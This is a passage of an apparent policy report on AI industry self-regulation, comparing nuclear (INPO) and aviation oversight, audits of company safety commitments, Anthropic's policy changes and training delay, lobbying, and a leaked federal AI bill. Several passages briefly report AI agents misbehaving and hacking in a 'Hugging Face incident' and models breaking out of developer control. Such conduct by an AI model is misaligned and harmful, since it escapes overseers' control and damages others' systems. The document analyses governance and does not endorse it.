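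The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies (*Changing Business as Usual*, National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011). At that time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Many of the inspectors worked for other utilities, but none worked for the utility under inspection. They spent two weeks at the site and graded it from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president privately read out every grade to the heads of all 26 utilities. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

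Low grades also cost money. The utilities insured their plants through a jointly owned company, which charged less for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and none ever tried.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that could close a plant, backed up INPO. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The utility's response did not satisfy them, and their concerns led the NRC to order a shutdown. INPO convened a panel, which condemned the utility's plan for restarting the plant. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, and the other utilities learned to take INPO seriously.

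INPO's inspectors also had the knowledge to judge what they saw. INPO matched the industry's salaries, which government agencies often cannot do, and spent about $99 million in 2010. It had inspectors look at how people ran a plant and discouraged them from just working through a checklist.

The evidence that INPO made plants safer is less rigorous than the evidence from Gujarat. Rees based his book on more than a hundred interviews. *Changing Business as Usual* reports far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in a measure of radiation accidents since the 1980s, but other reforms after Three Mile Island may explain some of the improvement. All the utilities joined at about the same time, so there were no non-members to compare them with.

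INPO also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island. An NRC task force blamed the plant, the nuclear industry and the NRC itself for failing to learn enough from experience at other plants. INPO's own report on the case became public only because someone leaked it, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

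Confidentiality helps explain why utilities were candid with their inspectors. But it also means the public has never been able to see which plants receive poor grades, and has to take the institute's work largely on trust.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation regulators have long delegated some of their work to engineers employed by aircraft manufacturers, because the government lacks the staff and expertise to check every part of a new aircraft. In 2011, *Changing Business as Usual* still listed this practice alongside INPO as an example of industry policing that supplements government. By then, Boeing was selecting and managing the employees who certified its designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

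Boeing launched the 737 MAX that same year, under pressure from a new Airbus model that used less fuel. It wanted airlines to be able to switch to the plane without costly simulator training for their pilots. New software, called MCAS, could push the plane's nose down automatically when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

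The FAA had the legal power to stop the aircraft but lacked the information it needed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and none told the agency. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. As a result, the manuals for airline pilots did not mention the software.

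One disaster cannot show how often delegation fails, and airliners became very safe during decades in which regulators relied on it. But Boeing's engineers were less independent than the nuclear industry's inspectors. An INPO inspector could criticise a plant and then return to a job at another utility, while a Boeing engineer who held up the 737 MAX would have been delaying his or her own employer's most important product. Congress partly accepted this argument in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the people who do this delegated work and made it illegal for their supervisors to interfere.

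### Which conditions hold among AI developers

The condition with the best experimental support is that a company should not control its auditor, and AI companies currently fail it. The signatories of the White House accord will hire their own auditors, possibly before anyone has settled what the auditors should check, and the accord does not provide for a second team to repeat a sample of the tests.

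Outsiders also need data that the companies did not select. King and Lenox found Responsible Care disappointing, and they could show this only because the law required every plant to report its emissions, whether or not it had joined the program. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is one of them for now, because there is no public record of dangerous incidents inside each company comparable to the emissions data. OpenAI chose what to share with outside researchers about the Hugging Face incident.

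A self-regulating industry is also more likely to behave well if someone outside it can impose a penalty, as the NRC could. AI partly meets this condition. Developers know from the delay to GPT-5.6 that the government can hold back a release, but nobody has published a standard for them to work towards. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a discouraging precedent for an industry authority without federal oversight. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission set up a voluntary programme that left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices.

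AI developers share a common fate to some extent, because a disaster at one company would probably bring stricter rules for all. But King and Lenox note that nuclear utilities faced little competition from each other, because the government regulated their business. A utility lost almost nothing by helping another run its reactors safely. An AI developer that lends its best safety engineers to a rival may help that rival win customers, and the race models suggest that close competitors will be tempted to cut corners on safety even when they fear the same disaster.

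Few companies are at the frontier, which should make it easier for them to watch each other. In other respects, they look more like oil companies, and the oil spill commission doubted that INPO's methods would work unchanged in the oil industry. Reactors stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, while oil companies keep moving to new places and technologies, guard their trade secrets and worry that joint safety rules could break antitrust law. AI models change faster still, and no Chinese developer has signed the accord. Self-regulation could still work, since nuclear utilities also kept to themselves before Three Mile Island. But it took a partial meltdown to change that, and the Hugging Face incident, which did modest damage, may not have the same effect.

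The commission also insisted that a safety body be separate from the industry's lobbyists. It considered the American Petroleum Institute unfit for the role because the institute had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. The AI companies' planned authority could meet this condition if its founders gave it independent leadership and left lobbying to others. Because the authority will decide who qualifies as an auditor, it could also follow Gujarat's example by collecting audit fees in a common fund, assigning auditors at random and having a second team repeat some of their tests. Developers could then no longer shop for a lenient auditor. INPO's members already pay into a shared budget according to how many reactors they own, so companies can accept at least a common fund when they believe their industry's survival depends on it.

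## Audits of company promises

Outsiders who want to know whether AI developers keep their promises mostly have to work from what the companies choose to publish.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), to share information about risks with governments and each other, to guard their models against theft, and to report publicly on what the models could do. The White House set no penalties and assigned nobody to monitor the results.

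Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. One commitment, for example, was to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The companies had promised to keep them in a secure environment, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and limit access to staff whose jobs require it, and each of these promises became an indicator.

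Two of the researchers then separately scored every company on every indicator, using only documents the company had released by the end of 2024. A company got the point if the documents showed it had done what it promised. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. Anthropic earned two of the three points for model weight security. It had described its security practices and mentioned an insider risk programme, but had not specifically stated that it restricted access to the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft also earned two points, and missed the third because they described no insider risk programme.

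The average score across all the commitments was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple came last with 13%. On protecting weights the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's detailed results give 23%, because they award Palantir full marks where the summary counts it among the zeros.)

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a breach. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its models. Several signatories build few models of their own and so have little to guard. The 17% therefore doesn't show whether the weights are safe, but it does show that the public has almost no way of knowing. Wang and colleagues think the companies could disclose more without helping thieves, since at least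 one company had met each of the three indicators.

Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. The average score for watermarking or otherwise marking AI-made images and sound was 92%, but half of the companies made no models that generate images or sound and received most or all of their points by default. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point also does not show that the promise changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information about their models with the government.

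Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments. Each commitment should specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. Commitments should also fit each company's role, so that a firm that builds no models does not promise to protect model weights. Finally, companies should have to report publicly on what they did about each promise, perhaps six months after signing. The White House accord of September 2026 does not clearly meet the third recommendation, since its auditors report to company boards.

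### What the safety frameworks promise

Safety frameworks ought to be easier to audit than the White House commitments, because each company writes its own and can be as precise as it likes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues), published by the research organisation SaferAI in December 2025, assesses twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company looks for risks, decides how much risk is acceptable and reduces risk, as well as who makes and checks the decisions.

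Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The gap between the best existing practice and the typical company was widest in governance, where the scores were 75% and 20%. The median company scored zero for having a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company can appoint a risk officer without any new science, whereas weak methods for measuring a model's danger may reflect the state of the science.

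Vague wording is a different problem. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. For major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider". A company that promises only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so looser wording lowers a company's risk of being fined.

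Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company could be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers more of what companies do. The edition that SaferAI compared with its own work had 33 indicators in six areas. SaferAI also found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and the institute reached a similar verdict in July 2026.

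### Computing power and staff

Promises to spend money or scarce resources are a harder test, because keeping them means giving something up. In 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to prevent disasters from future AI far more capable than people, and promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team. Every research and product group at an AI company wants more computing power, so giving up a fifth of it would have been a serious sacrifice.

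Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work across the company. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and that they would delay releases if necessary.

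Leike was in a position to know, so his account is a strong reason to doubt that OpenAI was honouring the pledge. It is not proof, because he gave no figures and a research team can run short of computing power even with a generous share. Although the pledge included a number, outsiders cannot easily check it unless OpenAI publishes how much computing power it had, how much the team used and what other work it counted as safety research.

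A Bloomberg columnist asked the leading AI companies how many people they employed on safety, and they declined to answer. At the columnist's request, Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

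OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimate was too low, but none would provide a better one. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number working to reduce risks. xAI did not respond.

The objection is plausible, since an engineer who spends half the week on safeguards may not mention it on LinkedIn. Glass.ai tried to allow for this by counting generously, including people with vague job titles, participants in schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws, and safety fellows on temporary contracts. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would be only about a tenth of the workforce. There is no agreed figure for how many safety staff are enough, and a small team can invent a safeguard that protects every user. The count is therefore weak evidence of neglect, but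 the companies could easily have corrected it.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

In 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI explains. Keeping that promise could have required a far greater sacrifice than giving up staff or computing power. In the 2024 version, Anthropic restated a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if its abilities were well below the relevant danger threshold or if the stronger safeguards were ready. It also gave the company some leeway if a model turned out to need safeguards that it could not provide immediately, in which case the company would act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime.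 But Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

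The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it commits to itself is clearest for AI that could do the work of a top research team. Anthropic sets this threshold at a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a powerful state, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of all its critical development work, systematic tests of how its models behave, and public reports on the risks. These measures might meet the recommendation, but if they don't, the policy no longer obliges Anthropic to stop in every case.

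Anthropic still promises to delay models at this level in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that its own is safe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when the original promise would have mattered most.

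Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

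The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. American politics had turned towards growth and competition. Some of the stronger safeguards might also be impossible for any single company to put in place alone. The research institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

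The race models support the argument about competitors, since in them one firm's restraint often achieves little if its rivals carry on. Anthropic was also open about what it was doing. It could have kept the old promise in name by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always pass, and it explained why it had not. The old policy also led Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and to turn on its stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. Version 3.0 adds a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with a public outside review in some cases.

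Still, Anthropic gave up the promise even though, by its own account, the situation it feared, in which it paused and reckless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. An auditor would not find a broken promise, because the company rewrote it first. The main reason for dropping the promise was competitive pressure, which it was mainly supposed to withstand. Anthropic would prefer that third parties judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, which would remove the disadvantage of being the only company to stop.

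### A six-week delay

Nine months after the revision, Anthropic did slow down without waiting for its competitors. Its chief executive had argued for a slowdown that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could attempt. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet.

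Amodei proposed pacing, meaning that companies would limit how fast capabilities advance so that safety work could keep up. He wanted companies first to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, then companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and then an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to take the first step on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

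Alongside the second essay, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It planned to use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

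The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, used a model to estimate how long the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities. The median was only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold. The estimate covers only timing, and the delay could be worth much more than two or three days if Anthropic uses it to fix a serious weakness in its security.

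A second promise may slow progress more. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise while AI was taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to calculate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little, because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

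In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. They are small by Amodei's own standard, since he wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. But he did not expect Anthropic to gain that much time alone, and his plan depends on governments and other companies joining in.

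Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that Anthropic will decide when it has done enough. But the post also cites good evidence that the delay is real. In an October filing to investors, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic disclosed that it was delaying the training run by more than a month to protect its weights from theft, and a false statement in that filing could have brought legal trouble.

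It is harder to say how much Anthropic lost through the delay. It released new models on November 9, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay. Anthropic seems to have lost more from an earlier decision. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That estimate is the company's own, made months afterwards. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check the dates and the safety work for the current delay, if they are free to publish what they find.

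## The lobbying record: how companies try to shape the law

AI developers can rewrite their own promises but not a law, so it matters what they ask legislators for. The danger is regulatory capture, which *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as policy that goes against the public interest because industry influenced the policymakers. By this definition, a law that serves the public interest is not capture even if companies lobbied for it, nor is a bad law that industry had no part in.

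### Channels of influence

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from universities, government and civil society. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. For example, companies tell officials that regulation would help China win an AI race, or offer their own safety frameworks as the natural starting point for a law.

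Experts named advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, in 13 interviews, and academic capture in ten. Companies fund research and own the computing power that academics need, so they can favour the questions and people that suit them. One researcher recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. In nine interviews, experts described control of information, such as OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

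They disagreed about the revolving door, in which people move between government and industry. Some thought it was not yet a major problem, but two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the European Union's AI Act.

These counts measure how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any law. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random or approach anyone who worked for a developer at the time, and their list may have prompted some of the answers. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

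One expert thought the most important stage comes before a bill exists, because early framing determines what the draft looks like. OpenAI was active at that stage in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the company published a blueprint for a federal law the day after a White House executive order on AI, and that Sam Altman met congressional leaders the same week. This is ordinary advocacy, and it would amount to capture only if it led to a law that served OpenAI at the public's expense.

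### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in a group led from Trinity College Dublin, tried to count these practices. Their paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), lists 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market power, evasion of the law, and influence on research and public debate. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms, most often influence on debate and evasion of the law. The most common argument in industry's favour, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

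The results depend heavily on where the articles came from. The researchers drew 25 of them from a pool they had collected while discussing capture with each other, and all 25 contained at least one mechanism of capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits, and 11 of those contained none. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, and the revolving door appeared in 24% of the first and 5% of the second. Even the Reuters sample may overstate how common these mechanisms are, because disputes are more likely to make the news than useful meetings between companies and regulators.

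Many of the 249 instances would also not meet the definition that Wei and colleagues use. A company that ignores copyright law adds to the total even if it has not influenced any policymaker. The two readers of each article often disagreed at first. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their study is a useful catalogue of methods, but its counts cannot support that conclusion.

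### State laws and election money

The longest-running fight over AI law in Washington has been about preemption, or whether a national law should override state laws. Technology companies argue that following different rules in each state is expensive. The CCIA, one of their trade groups, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Almost all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

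The campaign has mostly failed so far. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's main sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. That bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed changing it to allow stricter state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports.

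The number of people lobbying on AI in the United States more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It also spent at least $90,000 in one year promoting policies in California that favour data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). A company can therefore ask for safety rules while also lobbying for its commercial interests.

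The sums spent on elections are much larger. Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, though he had many interests besides AI. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Birhane and colleagues say the pledges came to tens of millions of dollars, to promote policies friendly to the industry. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and then took back $25 million, according to a report that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He also quotes an observer, Jay Shooster, who thought groups supporting safety rules had proved much stronger than people in Washington expected.

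Democrats, who have mostly resisted preemption, won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The industry's spending may have limited its losses, but it did not produce the Congress that opponents of regulation wanted.

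### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly circulating its own draft of a federal AI law in Congress. The draft would require developers to publish safety frameworks, test their most capable models and have outsiders evaluate them. Most of the argument was about the part that sets out how the government could stop a dangerous model.

The process would begin with evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency or official could suspend it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

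To win, the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points to further hurdles in the leaked text. The Commerce Secretary would have to approve the case personally, explain how and when the catastrophe could happen, and prove that no milder measure would prevent it. The judge would decide without deferring to the department's expertise. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it.

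The draft's requirement that a risk be imminent could be harder to meet than its requirement about the risk's size. Wiblin asks whether a court could stop a model that had a credible 10% chance of causing human extinction next year. With a world population of about 8 billion, that is an expected loss of 800 million lives, far above the threshold of 50. But the draft also requires the danger to be "present or impending", and Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether this one would qualify.

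The draft would override state laws on publishing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents, including most of the main AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also lists the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The leaked text does not connect that clause to the part that overrides state law, so as written the states would keep the power. Wiblin finds it hard to see why the clause is there unless Anthropic meant to remove that power.

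Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. He objected that it tells the judge to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, but not the harm the public might suffer without one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with offering more than other frontier developers had. He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, but found it weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules. He also criticised it for not requiring auditors to have a licence. He expects that without this requirement auditors would compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits, as auditors in Gujarat did. Mowshowitz collects these reactions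 in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Four months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written in its *Advanced AI Framework* that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal system at least matched the framework's strongest measures. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's Senate Bill 53, questioned whether the draft met that condition, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026).

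The draft does not seem to meet the condition for overriding state laws, which was to match the strongest measures. The framework suggested that governments explore licensing evaluators and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. The draft has no licensing, and Anthropic is still working on how to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. One option in the framework would have let the government act against a "significant" risk, whether or not it was imminent. Another would have allowed an immediate halt in an emergency, which would lapse if a court did not uphold it. Under the draft, the court has to agree first. Anthropic had presented these as options and said that governments could start with a lighter approach, but a law that takes the lighter approach does not meet the condition.

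Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied on October 18. He described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas for a few congressional offices, not everything Anthropic wanted. He said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit state or federal regulation. He defended the court's role because the power to halt a model is open to abuse, but accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. In response to the summer's incidents, the draft would also let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally and require developers to report a model that broke out and gained access to outside systems. Mowshowitz, who quotes the reply at length, calls the power over internal use a big improvement.

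Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider it. That law, Senate Bill 53, is mainly about what developers must disclose and report, and a threshold that is sensible for that purpose may be much too high for deciding when a government can intervene. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Wiblin notes that the changes Anthropic has described would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate developers' ability to shut down a model, but not order a halt themselves.

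Anthropic had good reason to fear giving the federal government too much discretion. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. In June, export controls forced it to cut off access to two of its models for nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. That fear could explain why Anthropic's draft bill relies so heavily on a judge. It does not explain why the states should also lose powers, since they could check a hostile or negligent president. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same federal court, which would keep Anthropic's protection against arbitrary orders without leaving everything to one official.

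### Two opposite stories about capture

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture can mean opposite things. Some mean that companies lobby for weak rules or none. Others mean that the leading companies exaggerate the dangers of AI so that governments will impose strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. A leaked draft of a Trump executive order took the second view, blaming state AI laws on the "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, made the related argument that Anthropic's bill would classify too many models as frontier models and hurt startups, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

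The evidence for the first story is stronger. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would get weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The push for preemption, the election spending by Meta and the super PAC, and the parts of Anthropic's draft that make a model hard to stop also fit the first story. Those parts of the draft would protect Anthropic's rivals as much as Anthropic, so a company that wanted to use the law against its rivals would have little reason to write them.

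The size thresholds also count against the second story. Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if it trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so most startups would be exempt. One expert interviewed added that the cost of compliance is a trivial barrier to entry when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

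A milder version of the second story is more plausible. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. For example, the framework would make developers publish a risk report at least every six months, which Anthropic already does. But a sincere company would also want its rivals to meet its own standard, and the public might benefit either way.

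Lobbying helps distinguish sincere concern from self-interest only when the two would lead a company to act differently. Support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity when the rule would burden the company more than its rivals, or when it goes well beyond what the company already does. Anthropic's support for Senate Bill 53 in September 2025 is modest evidence of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the company backed the state law, which included reporting duties and possible fines, although it preferred federal rules. A year later, it was circulating a bill that would override most of that law.

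Another test is to compare what a company says in public with what it asks for in private. Wei and colleagues note that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private. Outsiders can rarely check this, but the leak let them do so for Anthropic, and the private draft was weaker than the public framework. Some of the difference may reflect what Anthropic thought Congress would pass. If legislators published the drafts that companies send them, outsiders could make the same comparison for OpenAI, Google and Meta.

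Anthropic's lobbying in the new Congress will be a better test of its motives. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which weakens Cimino's argument that some members would insist on limiting regulation. If Anthropic then supports a version of the FRONTIER Act that leaves stricter state laws in place and gives the government a workable power to halt models, the October draft will look more like a poor compromise. If it still asks Congress to override those laws without offering a stronger federal standard in return, self-interest will be the better explanation.

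## The government record: what states have asked of developers

While Congress argued about preemption, the White House asked developers for promises. The accord of September 29, 2026 followed a summer of hacking incidents that gave officials a strong reason to ask for a lot. It is therefore a good test of whether an elected government demands more than companies would offer anyway.

### The White House accord

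The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Under the first, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack into other systems.

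The monitoring applies during training as well as after release, so the accord covers models that a company never sells, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

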